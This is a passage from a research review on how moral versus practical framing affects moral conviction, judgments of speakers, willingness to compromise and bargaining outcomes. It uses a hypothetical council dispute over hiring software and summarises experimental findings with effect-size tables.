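That seems to conflict with *Moralized Health-Related Persuasion Undermines Social Cohesion*, which argues that once people have found signs of immorality in someone, the impression is very hard to correct. The difference is probably that Jeff had done nothing wrong. Participants had assumed something bad about him because they lacked information, and a single fact was enough to correct that. If a councillor's colleagues merely assume that she doesn't care about discrimination, she may be able to change their opinion of her by saying that she does. That would be harder if they thought her vote for the software was itself wrong.

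*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* reports that each side also exaggerates how far the other's moral aims differ from its own, partly by underestimating the values they share and partly by overestimating how strongly its own members hold their own values. However, *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil* found that partisans doubt their opponents' intelligence more than their morals.

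None of this shows that moral arguments make people think worse of their opponents. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested that possibility with 715 American adults. Five groups each read a climate message based on one moral value (care, fairness, loyalty to the group, respect for authority or purity), and a sixth was the control. The researchers predicted that people who read a message matching their own values would feel more outrage at those unconcerned about the environment and a stronger wish to avoid them. They found no evidence of either, although the messages' effect on willingness to mix with such people varied with political ideology.

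One short message may be too weak to change feelings about a subject that many Americans have already moralized. The experiment also tested whether a matching moral value made a difference, rather than comparing a moral frame with a practical one. Still, its result is a reason to interpret the surveys cautiously. People with strong moral conviction may be hostile to opponents, but a single moral speech wouldn't necessarily make a listener hostile.

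### What a neutral listener does with an accusation

So far, nearly all the people judging someone's character had a side in the dispute. A debate judge is supposed to be neutral, and so would have no opponents to feel angry at. But the judge may have to rely on what each speaker says about the facts, and an accusation against a speaker could make that speaker's statements less believable.

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) came close to testing this in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 college students and then 199 American adults a series of scientific claims, each attributed to a named researcher. The claims were invented or obscure, so that hardly anyone would have a prior opinion. One was that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence attacking the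 research, the researcher or both. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale, with instructions to judge its truth and not the scientist.

The table shows how much each attack changed the average rating, compared with the same claims presented alone. Negative numbers mean people found the claim less convincing.

| Attack | Students | Adults |
|---|---:|---:|
| The study had a serious flaw | −0.63 | −0.57 |
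| The scientist fabricated data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The first four attacks, which included those on honesty and motives, worked about equally well. The last two, on competence, had no statistically significant effect. A payment from a company hurt a claim about as much as a missing control group did, although Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do the most damage. Research on partisan opinion suggests that partisans mostly think their opponents are stupid, so they may tend to make the accusation least likely to persuade an outsider.

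It can be reasonable to lose some confidence after such an attack. A reader who cannot check the data depends on the scientist's honesty, and someone who has fabricated results once may do it again. The same information matters much less when the listener can check the speaker's argument. If a councillor shows from the vendor's public price list that the software is affordable, her ties to the vendor do not change the prices. Expertise may help people make this distinction. Barnes and colleagues mention a study by Wolters and colleagues in which a researcher's methods affected credibility much more than the source of funding did. They suggest that the result may have differed partly because the participants were scientists.

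The attacks in these experiments were probably more effective than they would be in a dispute between two speakers. The experiments presented the accusation as fact, in some cases as the finding of an ethics committee. The scientist never replied, and no rival stood to gain from the charge. Participants also read about fraud and payments, which bear directly on whether someone is telling the truth. Calling a councillor complicit in discrimination attacks her concern for other people, but she could report the error rates accurately without it. These experiments did not test whether a neutral listener would trust her figures less after such a charge.

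### How speakers who weigh consequences come across

A speaker who gives practical reasons may lose moral standing even if nobody accuses them of anything. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) describes research by Kreps and Monin (2014) that compared speakers who argued from consequences with speakers who argued from absolute values. Listeners thought that those who cited consequences moralized the issue less, and therefore considered them less moral. Ordinary listeners do not seem to hear an argument about consequences as a moral one, although many philosophers hold that consequences are what make an act right or wrong. A councillor who supports audited use because it would treat the most applicants fairly may sound as though she is only talking about efficiency.

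Research on moral dilemmas has found something similar. Uhlmann and colleagues asked people about passengers in an overloaded lifeboat who could throw a dying man overboard to keep it from sinking. On average, participants thought throwing him overboard was the more moral choice, yet they saw a person who chose to do so as lower in empathy and integrity than one who refused. Bauman and Helzer also cite experiments by Everett and colleagues in which people who followed moral rules in such dilemmas seemed more trustworthy than people who maximized good results. Participants in these experiments were outside observers with nothing at stake, so their reactions are better evidence of how a neutral judge would react than the surveys of partisans.

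Even considering a trade-off can count against someone. Tetlock and colleagues told participants about Robert, who had to choose between spending $100,000 to save one child's life and spending it on hospital improvements that could benefit many people. Kovacheff and colleagues report that participants wanted to punish him for weighing the options, even though he chose to save the child. Listeners who think the answer should have been obvious might react similarly to a speaker who lays out the advantages and drawbacks of the hiring software before rejecting it.

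The practical speaker may still win the argument. Rom and colleagues found that people who chose by consequences seemed less moral but more competent, and a judge who wants to know which policy will work has reason to value competence. The lifeboat study also shows that observers can prefer an action while thinking less of the person who takes it. A judge could likewise vote for audited use and still think less of the councillor who proposed it. All these experiments measured impressions of people, and a lower opinion of a speaker affects the verdict only if the judge lets it.

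### Costs to the speaker who moralizes

People can also turn against a speaker who tells them they are doing wrong. In Skitka and colleagues' model of moralization, open attempts to change someone's moral views can provoke a defensive reaction and harden the original position. In *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012), Minson and Monin found that people rated vegetarians less favorably after first imagining how vegetarians would judge meat eaters. The dislike came from people who felt accused, and a judge who has never bought or defended hiring software has less reason to feel that way. This reaction therefore probably hurts a speaker who needs to win over opponents more than one who only needs to persuade a third party.

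A neutral listener might instead reject the value the speaker appeals to. In *Green and Good?*, participants rated a climate message as less effective when it relied on a moral value they did not share, while a matching value brought no measurable gain. A speaker who does not know the judge's values therefore risks weakening the argument by appealing to one moral value, with no clear benefit if it matches.

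Moral language also makes it harder to change position later. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, compared reactions to leaders who gave up a moral stance and leaders who gave up a practical one. Audiences treated the moral stance as a stronger commitment and saw the leaders who abandoned it as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even people who agreed with the new position judged them this way, so partisan disappointment cannot fully explain the reaction.

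This makes audited use a worse option for the councillor who called the software discriminatory than it was before her speech. But the speech harms her in this way only if she later softens her position, so she avoids that harm if the council adopts the ban and the matter ends there.

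## Experiments that give the same issue a moral or a practical frame

The surveys could not show whether moralizing an issue makes people refuse compromise. An experimenter can test this by randomly assigning people to read either a moral or a practical argument about the issue. Kodapanakkal and colleagues ran three such experiments, the last two about hiring algorithms, the technology in the city's dispute.

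### Two technologies and three kinds of message

The first experiment had 2,151 participants and was about crime-surveillance technology. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015 participants, were about hiring algorithms. All the participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody was in more than one experiment. The researchers picked these technologies because most people's attitudes toward them are fairly new, although public debate about them often uses moral language. They wanted one that governments use and that threatens privacy, and another that mostly private companies use and that can discriminate.

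Every persuasive message was against the technology. The control group read only a neutral description of what the technology does and who uses it. The other groups read the same description, followed by some disadvantages and a factual example of one. In the practical messages, the disadvantages were expense and inefficiency. The first experiment had two moral messages, one about harm and misuse and the other about intrusion and lost liberty. The second and third experiments had only one, which combined harm with unfairness.

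After reading, participants rated their support for the technology and answered the two standard questions about moral conviction, all on seven-point scales. In the first two experiments, they had answered the same questions a week earlier, after reading only the neutral description, so the researchers could see how each person changed. Few people dropped out between the two surveys. The third experiment had no earlier survey and relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable.

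Before they read any arguments, participants already saw these technologies as moral issues to some degree. Their average moral conviction was between 4.65 and 5, somewhat above the middle of the scale. The experiments therefore mostly tested whether a message can strengthen or weaken an existing moral view. They provide less evidence about issues that hardly anyone sees as moral yet.

### Similar persuasion, opposite effects on moral conviction

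The table shows the effect of each message relative to the neutral description, as Cohen's d. A negative number for support means that the message made people less supportive of the technology.

| Experiment | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1, crime surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | 0.24 |
| 1, crime surveillance | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | 0.16 |
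| 1, crime surveillance | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2, hiring algorithms | Moral | −0.44 | 0.22 |
| 2, hiring algorithms | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3, hiring algorithms | Moral | −0.78 | 0.55 |
| 3, hiring algorithms | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical messages were about equally persuasive, but they moved moral conviction in opposite directions. In the third experiment, moral conviction was about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher among people who read the moral message than among those who read the practical one, even though the two groups' support for hiring algorithms was nearly the same. A council that only asked residents whether they favored a ban would miss this difference.

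All the effects on moral conviction were statistically significant except the drop after the practical message in the first experiment, which was marginal (p = .08). That experiment was designed to test something else, namely whether people are more persuaded by a message that matches their own moral values. It found no sign of this, and the researchers treated the results on moral conviction as exploratory. They then predicted the same pattern in advance for the second and third experiments and found it both times, which makes it unlikely to be a fluke.

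The effects were larger in the third experiment, but it is not clear why. Participants in the first two may have remembered their answers from the week before and tried to be consistent.

The falls in moral conviction are the best experimental evidence so far of de-moralization, and only a comparison with a control group could show them. If an experiment compares only a moral and a practical message, a difference in moral conviction could mean that the moral message raised it, that the practical message lowered it, or both. Marietta (2008) had this problem because it had no control group. According to Kodapanakkal and colleagues, people in that study who read moral rhetoric reasoned in more absolute terms than people who read pragmatic rhetoric, and held more intense attitudes on at least two of the issues. But the study also had too few participants and did not directly measure moral conviction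 or compromise.

Van Zant and Moore (2015) compared moral, pragmatic and ambiguous justifications for a policy and found no difference in moral conviction. Kodapanakkal and colleagues suspect that the justifications were too short to change it. That is plausible, since their own messages included several arguments and an example, but the two sets of experiments also differed in other ways. An experiment that varied only the length of the message would show whether length was the reason.

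It is also unclear whether the moral messages worked through their wording or through the facts they contained. The moral message gave an example of harm or bias and the practical message gave an example of cost or inefficiency, so the two groups learned different facts. In the city's dispute, by contrast, both speeches rest on the same error rates. Someone who first learns from the message that hiring software can be biased has a good reason to take a more moral view of it, even if the message never uses the word "immoral". To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts.

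*How Emotional Frames Moralize and Polarize Political Attitudes* (Clifford, 2019) reports three experiments on new debates about food politics. Persuasive messages, especially ones that provoked anger and disgust, led people to see the issues in more moral terms, and the effect of reading a message once lasted at least two weeks. This is some evidence that readers don't simply echo a moral message. Someone who was only echoing it might say, just after reading that a technology is immoral, that their position reflects their moral beliefs, then forget about it by the next day. Nobody has shown that the drop in moral conviction after a practical message also lasts two weeks.

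Practical messages may also fail to make an issue less moral for the people with the strongest convictions. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite an experiment by Luttrell and colleagues in which practical messages persuaded people who did not see the issue as moral but failed to persuade those who did. The average drops of 0.10 to 0.20 could therefore come mainly from people who started with only mild moral views.

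### What the messages did to compromise

Only the third experiment measured willingness to compromise, and it did so in three ways. The first was much like Ryan's candidate study: participants rated how likely they were to support each of two candidates for a mayoral nomination. Both candidates shared the participant's position on the hiring algorithm, but only one would make concessions in return for gains elsewhere. Second, participants rated how willing they would be to work with each of two managers, who differed in the same way and had the power to decide whether to use the algorithm.

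The third measure was a game with real payoffs, adapted from one by Delton, DeScioli and Ryan. The researchers told participants that they would negotiate with someone who held the opposite view. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to none. There was a deal only if both chose the same policy, so a player who held out for their favorite risked getting no deal. Each policy gave the opponent a different share of the payoff, from nothing to everything in steps of a fifth. The researchers measured participants' willingness to compromise by the share their chosen policy gave the opponent.

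The table shows the results as Cohen's d, with p-values in parentheses. A dash marks a comparison not included in the published results table.

| Measure | Moral compared with control | Moral compared with practical | Practical compared with control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Support for the uncompromising candidate | 0.22 (.005) | 0.16 (.043) | – |
| Support for the compromising candidate | – | −0.11 (.138) | −0.07 (.384) |
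| Willingness to work with the uncompromising manager | 0.15 (.049) | 0.14 (.078) | – |
| Willingness to work with the compromising manager | – | −0.25 (< .001) | 0.04 (.582) |
| Opponent's share in the game | −0.16 (.038) | – | −0.06 (.438) |

All seven comparisons involving the moral message point toward less compromise, and five are statistically significant. The moral message made the uncompromising candidate more attractive but did not clearly make the compromising one less so. For managers, by contrast, the clearest result was that readers of the moral message were less willing than readers of the practical message to work with the manager who would make concessions. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had predicted that the moral message would reduce compromise, which makes the results more credible. But three of the five significant results only just passed the usual threshold, and one or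 two would remain significant under a stricter threshold that allowed for ten comparisons.

In the game, people who read the moral message offered their opponents less than people who read the neutral description did. The effect was small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the reader of the moral message would have offered less about 54 or 55 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference.

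The published game results do not directly compare the moral message with the practical one. The two estimates, −0.16 and −0.06, differ by 0.10, which would probably not be statistically significant with about 340 people in each group. So the evidence that people are less willing to compromise under a moral frame than under a practical one comes from the ratings of candidates and managers, where two of the four direct comparisons were significant.

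The practical message also didn't make people more willing to compromise than the neutral description did, although the researchers had expected it to. It lowered moral conviction, but it also turned people against the algorithm and made them more certain and more extreme, which may have canceled out any increase in willingness to compromise. For the city, this suggests that arguing for the ban on grounds of cost would hurt the chances of audited use less than a moral speech might. But it gives no reason to expect residents to like audited use more than if they had heard no argument.

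Besides moral conviction, the moral message raised certainty, extremity, importance and centrality (effects between 0.32 and 0.55), so moral conviction may not be why it reduced compromise. Certainty and extremity probably don't explain the result by themselves, since the practical message raised both without significantly reducing compromise in the game. But only the moral message raised importance, centrality and moral conviction, so any of these three could be responsible.

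### Anger, disgust and thoughts of money

Kodapanakkal and colleagues also looked for what caused the changes in moral conviction. In the second and third experiments, they asked participants how risky and how beneficial the algorithm seemed, and how much it made them feel anger, disgust, fear, gratitude or being "creeped out". In the third, they also asked how much participants had thought about the algorithm's financial cost, and about costs and benefits in general, when deciding whether to support it. A factor was a plausible cause only if the two messages affected it differently and it was related to moral conviction in the right direction.

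Anger and disgust came closest to explaining the increase in moral conviction. The moral message raised both relative to the neutral description, with effects in the two experiments of 0.32 and 0.37 for anger and 0.23 and 0.42 for disgust. The practical message changed neither. People who felt more disgust also had more moral conviction in both experiments, while anger was related to moral conviction only in the second. Perceived risk did not explain the increase, because both messages raised it, and neither did fear, because it was unrelated to moral conviction.

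Attention to financial cost was the best candidate for explaining the decrease in moral conviction. The practical message increased this attention considerably (d = 0.55), the moral message did not, and people who thought more about the cost had less moral conviction. Weighing costs and benefits in general did not qualify as an explanation. If this is right, a practical frame may de-moralize an issue by making people think about money, without getting them to compare the consequences more carefully. Kodapanakkal and colleagues point to a related result by Bastian and colleagues, in which financial considerations weakened the effect of moral conviction on whether people accepted mining.

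This part of the research is exploratory, because the researchers measured many possible causes and then picked out the ones that fit the pattern. They assigned the messages at random but not the feelings or thoughts, so the correlation between disgust and moral conviction doesn't show that disgust caused the conviction. People may have felt disgusted because they had come to see the algorithm as immoral. An experimenter could test the explanation about money by having all participants read the same moral message and then reminding a random half of them of the price.

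### Pictures, videos and threats as causes of moralization

Other researchers have tried to provoke the emotions more directly. In the experiments with pictures of aborted fetuses, Wisneski and Skitka presented the task as a recognition test in which people had to say as fast as they could whether a picture or a word had appeared on the screen. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt explain in *Attitude moralization* (2018) how the comparison pictures separated disgust from harm. Some showed animal abuse, which is disgusting and harmful but unrelated to abortion. Others showed overflowing toilets, which are disgusting but harmless, or ordinary objects such as chairs.

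The pictures stayed on the screen for either 250 milliseconds or 14 milliseconds, and 14 is too short for people to know what they have seen. In a pilot test, people who had seen the 14-millisecond pictures thought that abstract paintings conveyed more disgust, which suggests that even those pictures aroused it. Moral conviction rose only among people who had knowingly seen the fetuses, so disgust alone was evidently not enough to raise it. The pictures did not affect how important people thought abortion was. In a second experiment, disgust statistically accounted for the rise in moral conviction, while anger and perceived harm did not.

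Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, followed people for longer, on an issue few Americans had moralized. Over about a month, in one of their three studies, 239 American meat eaters watched videos about the suffering of farm animals and answered questions before, between and after them. Moral conviction about eating meat rose in 57 people, stayed about the same in 46 and fell slightly in 136.

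The 57 people whose moral conviction rose gained an average of 0.41 points per survey on a five-point scale, while the 136 whose conviction fell lost an average of 0.05. The average across everyone was a gain of less than a tenth of a point per survey. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that the people whose conviction fell were reacting against an obvious attempt to change them, and that accepting the message would have meant giving up something they enjoyed. In all three studies, people who found meat tastier moralized it less. The small average effects of the messages about technology may likewise combine large increases in some people with decreases in others.

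Emotion and what the researchers call moral piggybacking best predicted who would moralize. The emotions included guilt, shame, disgust and anger at the thought of eating meat. Moral piggybacking means connecting a new issue to a principle one already holds, such as that killing is wrong. In the third study, perceived animal suffering no longer predicted moralization once the analysis included these two factors. The moral speech for the hiring ban encourages piggybacking by calling the software's errors discrimination, which nearly everyone on the council already believes is wrong.

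However, these studies did not compare a moral frame with a practical one. Everyone saw the same kind of material, with no control group, so some people might have changed without seeing it. Sorting people by how much they changed also guarantees that one group will show an increase, even if part of it is random variation in their answers. Many people also left before the end, and only slightly more than half of the 434 invited to the study with 239 participants completed it.

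Opponents' behavior can also lead people to see an issue in more moral terms. D'Amore and colleagues ran three experiments in the Netherlands on the dispute over Zwarte Piet, or Black Pete, a blackface character in the yearly Saint Nicholas celebrations. All 823 participants opposed changing the character, and they read an invented news story about activists who wanted to change him. In one version the activists planned a public debate based on understanding and tolerance, and in the other they planned intimidation, provocation and, if necessary, violence. Both versions gave the activists the same goal and the same reason for it, that the character perpetuates racism.

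Participants who read about the threatening campaign had more moral conviction about keeping the character, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, 0.35 in the second and 0.17 in the third, which was by far the largest experiment. Anger, contempt and disgust toward the activists statistically accounted for the whole effect. The campaign gave participants no new argument about the character, so a change in tactics was enough to moralize the issue further. However, the effects were small, and the experiments did not compare moral and practical arguments. The results may apply more to a dispute in which people already feel they belong to a side than to a council's first discussion of hiring software.

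Emotions matter in these studies, but which ones matter varies. Disgust is the most consistent factor. It accounted for the effect of the abortion pictures and was associated with moral conviction in both of the experiments on hiring algorithms that measured it. In Clifford's experiments, anger helped explain moralization and was the only emotion that seemed to explain why opinions became more polarized, but it did not account for the effect of the abortion pictures. D'Amore and colleagues averaged anger, contempt and disgust into one score, so their results don't show which of the three mattered.

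### What arguing does to the person who argues

Someone who makes a moral case may also persuade themselves. Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues (2020), in *Why moral advocacy leads to polarization and proselytization*, asked people to defend their own position in writing, using either moral reasons or practical ones about economic consequences, costs and benefits. In the first of three studies, 255 Americans wrote about how many migrants the country should accept. A computer analysis measured how close their texts were in meaning to lists of words about values such as care, fairness, loyalty and purity, and about anger, contempt and disgust.

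As expected, people who gave moral reasons used more language about values and duties than people who gave practical ones. They also expressed more outrage in the first two studies, but not in the third. The two groups did not differ significantly in their use of language about outcomes and consequences in any of the three studies, though the word lists may have missed some practical reasoning, such as a calculation of what a policy would cost.

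The second study tested whether writing changed the writers' opinions. Australian students argued for or against a policy that would limit thermostats to 20 degrees Celsius in winter. The researchers excluded students who started out neutral and measured whether the remaining 218 became more or less extreme. Moral and practical writers did not differ significantly on average (p = .16). The researchers did find an indirect relationship, in which moral writers used more language about values, especially loyalty, authority and purity, and people who used more of it tended to become more extreme. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of moral language, so people who were becoming more extreme for other reasons may have written in more moral terms.

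The third study returned to migration, with 115 Americans after the researchers again excluded those who were neutral. This time moral language did not predict whether people became more extreme. The moral writers scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of how much they wanted to persuade others and how well they thought their arguments would work (p = .03). Despite its title, the article therefore provides only weak evidence that making a moral argument polarizes the person who makes it. The evidence that making one increases people's desire to persuade others is somewhat better, but it comes from a single small sample.

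None of the three studies had a control group, so we cannot tell whether moral writing made people more eager to persuade or practical writing made them less eager. Abeywickrama and colleagues also did not measure moral conviction or willingness to compromise after the writing task. Writing the moral speech rather than the practical one may make a council member more eager to deliver it, but we don't know whether it would also make her less willing to accept audited use.

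### A planned test of how people treat opponents

Experiments have rarely measured whether framing a policy in moral terms makes people treat their opponents worse. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, participants in Clifford's research who read morally framed messages said they would be more upset if people close to them disagreed, but this shows only how participants expected to feel. Höhne (2026) plans to measure behavior with money in a set of registered pilot studies, *Poralization by Moralization*.

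German adults will read about a policy and say what they think of it. A random half will then see the policy decision presented as an expression of moral character and values, and the other half will see it presented as a question of costs and benefits. Each participant will then play two dictator games, deciding alone how to divide a sum of money with another player. One game will be with someone who made the same decision about the policy, and the other with someone who made the opposite decision. The difference between the two amounts given away will measure hostility toward people who disagree.

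Because both groups will see the same decision, this design may come closer to separating the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts. But it has no neutral condition, so if the moral group treats opponents worse, the researchers won't know whether the moral frame increased hostility or the practical frame reduced it. Höhne scheduled the framing part for June to August 2026 and planned for 100 people in the first exploratory pilot. The March 2026 registration contains no results, and Höhne plans to use the pilots only to prepare a main experiment, which will be registered separately.

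## Bargaining experiments on disputes over values and disputes over resources

In most of the studies so far, people rated a compromise that someone else would make. In a bargaining experiment, participants have to reach one themselves, and they usually lose something if they fail. In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) ran three experiments in which participants bargained over political policies with real payoffs. The researchers expected people with more moral conviction to bargain less flexibly and to end up without a deal more often.

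### Bargaining over a policy for money

The research draws on the ultimatum game, a standard tool of behavioral economics. As Capraro (2018) explains in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, a proposer decides how to split a sum of money with a responder, who has a minimum acceptable offer. If the offer reaches that minimum, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest amount above zero and the responder would take it. Real players often behave differently, so turning down money isn't by itself a sign of moral conviction.

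The table shows an invented round about the city's hiring software, with $10 at stake. The proposer wants a ban and the responder wants full use, and each earns more the closer the settlement is to their own position. The last column multiplies the proposer's earnings by the chance of acceptance, which is also invented.

| Proposed policy | Proposer earns | Responder earns | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
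|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | $10 | $0 | 0% | $0.00 |
| Software only checks for missing documents | $8 | $2 | 30% | $2.40 |
| Audited use, staff review every rejection | $6 | $4 | 80% | $4.80 |
| Audited use, no staff review | $4 | $6 | 95% | $3.80 |
| Unaudited use, except for senior jobs | $2 | $8 | 100% | $2.00 |
| Full use | $0 | $10 | 100% | $0.00 |

A proposer who only wanted money would offer audited use with staff review. One who thinks the software is unjust might offer only to let it check for missing documents, which would halve her average earnings. If a responder's minimum is $4, for example, audited use with staff review would give the players $6 and $4, while the offer limited to document checks would leave both with nothing.

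Delton and colleagues found that participants with more moral conviction bargained more aggressively. Extremity also predicted tough bargaining, independently of moral conviction. Personal relevance did not, and importance had inconsistent effects. Ryan's earlier surveys found nearly the same pattern, so it seems to hold when people have money at stake too, although Ryan worked on both projects.

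Participants held their convictions before the experiments began, so these results can't show that moral conviction caused the tougher bargaining. The best evidence that it did is still the small effect of the moral message in the game Kodapanakkal and colleagues adapted from this research.

Liberals and conservatives also differed substantially in how intensely they moralized particular issues, so on some issues one side can probably compromise more easily than the other. When both sides moralize an issue, the most likely result is that they reach no deal.

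### How trading issues creates gains

In the invented round, each dollar one player gains comes from the other. Most real disputes involve several issues, and the parties often rank them differently. *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability* explains that both sides can then do better than by meeting halfway if each gives way on the issue that matters less to it. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling.

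Suppose a critic and a supporter of the hiring software are negotiating over whether staff review every rejection and how long the contract lasts. Getting the review is worth 8 points to the critic, and a short contract is worth 2. For the supporter, avoiding the review is worth 2 points and a long contract is worth 8. Each gets 5 points if they meet halfway on both issues, but 8 if the critic gets the review and the supporter gets the long contract.

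If the critic decides that it is wrong to tie the city to a discriminatory product for even one extra year, she can no longer offer the long contract. The trade then fails, although that concession would have lost her only 2 points. A moral claim about staff review would do less harm, because she gets the review in the trade anyway. Moralization should therefore do the most damage when it spreads to issues that a negotiator could otherwise concede with little loss.

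The critic may not see her refusal to compromise as a sacrifice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock* quotes Kodapanakkal and colleagues as saying that, for people with truly strong convictions, compromise would be like "compromising on the answer to 2 + 2."

### The same negotiation about values or resources

*The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions, problem solving* (Harinck, De Dreu and Van Vianen, 2000) compared disputes about interests, problems with a correct answer, and evaluations. People negotiating over interests made more trade-offs and reached better combined results for both sides. A field study found the same.

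Greater pessimism does not explain why the people negotiating over evaluations did worse. In a separate study in the same article, people in disputes about interests were more inclined than those in disputes about evaluations to think that one side could gain only at the other's expense, and they were less motivated to cooperate.

Harinck and De Dreu (2004), in *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements*, found that negotiators under little time pressure got stuck early more often than those in a hurry. Getting stuck led them to start looking for mutual gains when the dispute was about interests, but not when it was about values. Disputes about interests produced higher joint outcomes overall, especially when there was plenty of time. Extra meetings may therefore do little for a council that already sees the hiring software as a moral issue.

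Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts*, used a task that shows in more detail how such negotiations differ. Each of their 253 participants played the manager of a travel company that had to agree with another company on four of twelve hotel sites. One group read a company code that endorsed sustainable travel, and their top priority was protecting the ecosystem. In this version, the other company had values of its own, such as respect for local traditions. The second group read market research about customers who liked nightlife, and their top priority was nightlife. Here the other company had customers who wanted seclusion.

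Four of the sites suited the participant, four suited the other company and four were middle sites that neither side preferred. The most efficient offers combined some of each side's favorites and left out the middle sites. Participants made up to three offers to a simulated counterpart, which eventually proposed the best available deal if the participants had not found it.

The table compares the two versions. The first two rows include everyone. The last three include only people who received no negotiation advice, and the satisfaction row is further limited to those who reached the best deal.

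| Measure | Sustainability version | Nightlife version | Cohen's d |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Middle sites offered, out of 8 | 2.68 | 1.71 | 0.53 |
| Seeing the counterpart's offers as selfish (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.53 | 0.36 |
| Belief that a win-win solution is possible (1–7) | 5.10 | 6.07 | 0.86 |
| Satisfaction with the negotiation (1–7) | 4.79 | 5.47 | 0.71 |
| Respect for the counterpart as an equal (1–7) | 5.40 | 5.84 | 0.35 |

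People in the sustainability version saw less room for a deal that suited both companies, and they were less happy with the same deal. But the two groups didn't differ significantly in how efficiently their offers traded points. Similar proportions of each group reached the best deal, though the task steered everyone toward it.

*Whatever we negotiate is not what I like* (Schuster, Majer and Trötschel, 2020) reports two earlier experiments, with 176 and 310 participants. In both, people negotiating over values avoided trade-offs and offered more middle options, but joint outcomes were lower only in the second. Participants also saw a clash of values, although the two sides' values were different, not opposed.

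The preference for middle sites seems to conflict with the surveys, in which people with moral convictions rejected middle options. Schuster and colleagues suggest that people acting on values try to limit the harm on every issue instead of seeking the best overall result. A middle site harms the ecosystem a little, whereas a trade means giving up some sites entirely. If so, people may accept a middle option when they see it as a smaller harm and reject it when they see it as a wrong in itself. The moral speech for the hiring ban encourages people to see a middle option as a wrong in itself.

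Participants were also acting out a company's values, which is much weaker than holding a moral conviction. When asked whether values drove their first offer, the sustainability group averaged 4.53 on a five-point scale and the nightlife group 3.18, so the two versions differed as intended. But the points also stood for different things, and damage to an ecosystem is more serious than a lack of nightclubs. The experiments come close to moralizing a practical dispute while keeping the payoffs fixed, but they changed the reasons people had as well as the wording.

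According to Schuster and colleagues, 2012 experiments by Kouzakova and colleagues found that people in value conflicts were more personally involved and saw less common ground with the other side. In *At the Heart of a Conflict*, Kouzakova and colleagues found that conflicts over values produced a cardiovascular pattern that psychologists associate with threat, while conflicts over resources produced one they associate with rising to a challenge. Value conflicts also made people more concerned with preventing bad outcomes. Someone in that state may well prefer a safe middle site to an ambitious trade.

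### What helps negotiators reach a deal

In *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter*, Harinck and Druckman (2017) had 127 pairs negotiate over either values or resources. Some pairs first received one of three interventions: thinking positively about the other negotiator, emphasizing a shared identity, or considering transaction costs. Pairs negotiating over values generally reached lower joint outcomes than pairs negotiating over resources, but they did better than those pairs after thinking positively about each other. Emphasizing a shared identity did not raise joint outcomes in value conflicts, and Schuster and colleagues report that considering transaction costs did not help either.

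Harinck and Druckman traced the difference between the two kinds of conflict partly to logrolling and to forcing (pressing the other side to give in). The success of positive thinking fits with the evidence that moral disagreement makes people think badly of their opponents. But each of the eight combinations of conflict and intervention had only about 16 pairs, so the reversal needs a larger replication. In *Values and interests*, their follow-up on mediation, joint outcomes were best when the affirmation of the other side was implicit and the mediator was directive.

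Schuster and colleagues tested a different kind of help by having half of their participants read advice to be collaborative, curious and creative. In the sustainability version, the advice raised satisfaction with the best deal from 4.79 to 5.22, close to the level in the nightlife version, and removed the gap between the two versions in respect for the counterpart. It didn't lead this group to offer more efficient trades. Participants in the nightlife version tended to trade better after reading it, but even that improvement was uncertain. In a moralized dispute, such advice may make people more satisfied with a deal without helping them find one.

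### Conviction or bargaining tactic?

Taking a moral stand can also help someone win a larger share. Suppose the roles in the invented round were reversed, with the supporter of the software making the proposal and the critic responding. If the critic can convince the supporter beforehand that she will refuse any offer below $8, a supporter who cares about money will offer her $8 and keep $2. Economists call this a commitment. It works only if the other side believes it. If both sides commit to incompatible demands, they both get nothing.

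Kreps, Laurin and Merritt found that retreating from a moral stance harms a leader more than retreating from a practical one, so moral language can make a commitment more believable. A councillor who has publicly called the software discriminatory can therefore plausibly tell her colleagues that accepting it would harm her too much.

An experiment could separate tactics from conviction by varying whether the proposer learns the responder's minimum before making an offer. A high minimum can't win a better offer if the proposer never sees it, and it makes a deal less likely. Responders who use a moral stand as a tactic should therefore set a much higher minimum when the proposer will see it, while those acting on conviction should set about the same minimum either way.

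Another test is to offer money, since a negotiator who is moralizing as a tactic should accept a large enough offer. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod argue that negotiators cannot use material incentives to bypass people's deepest values. People may take such an offer as an insult, while a symbolic concession with no material value can make a deal possible. A bargainer could pretend to be insulted, though, so a refusal is better evidence of sincerity if the other side never learns of it.

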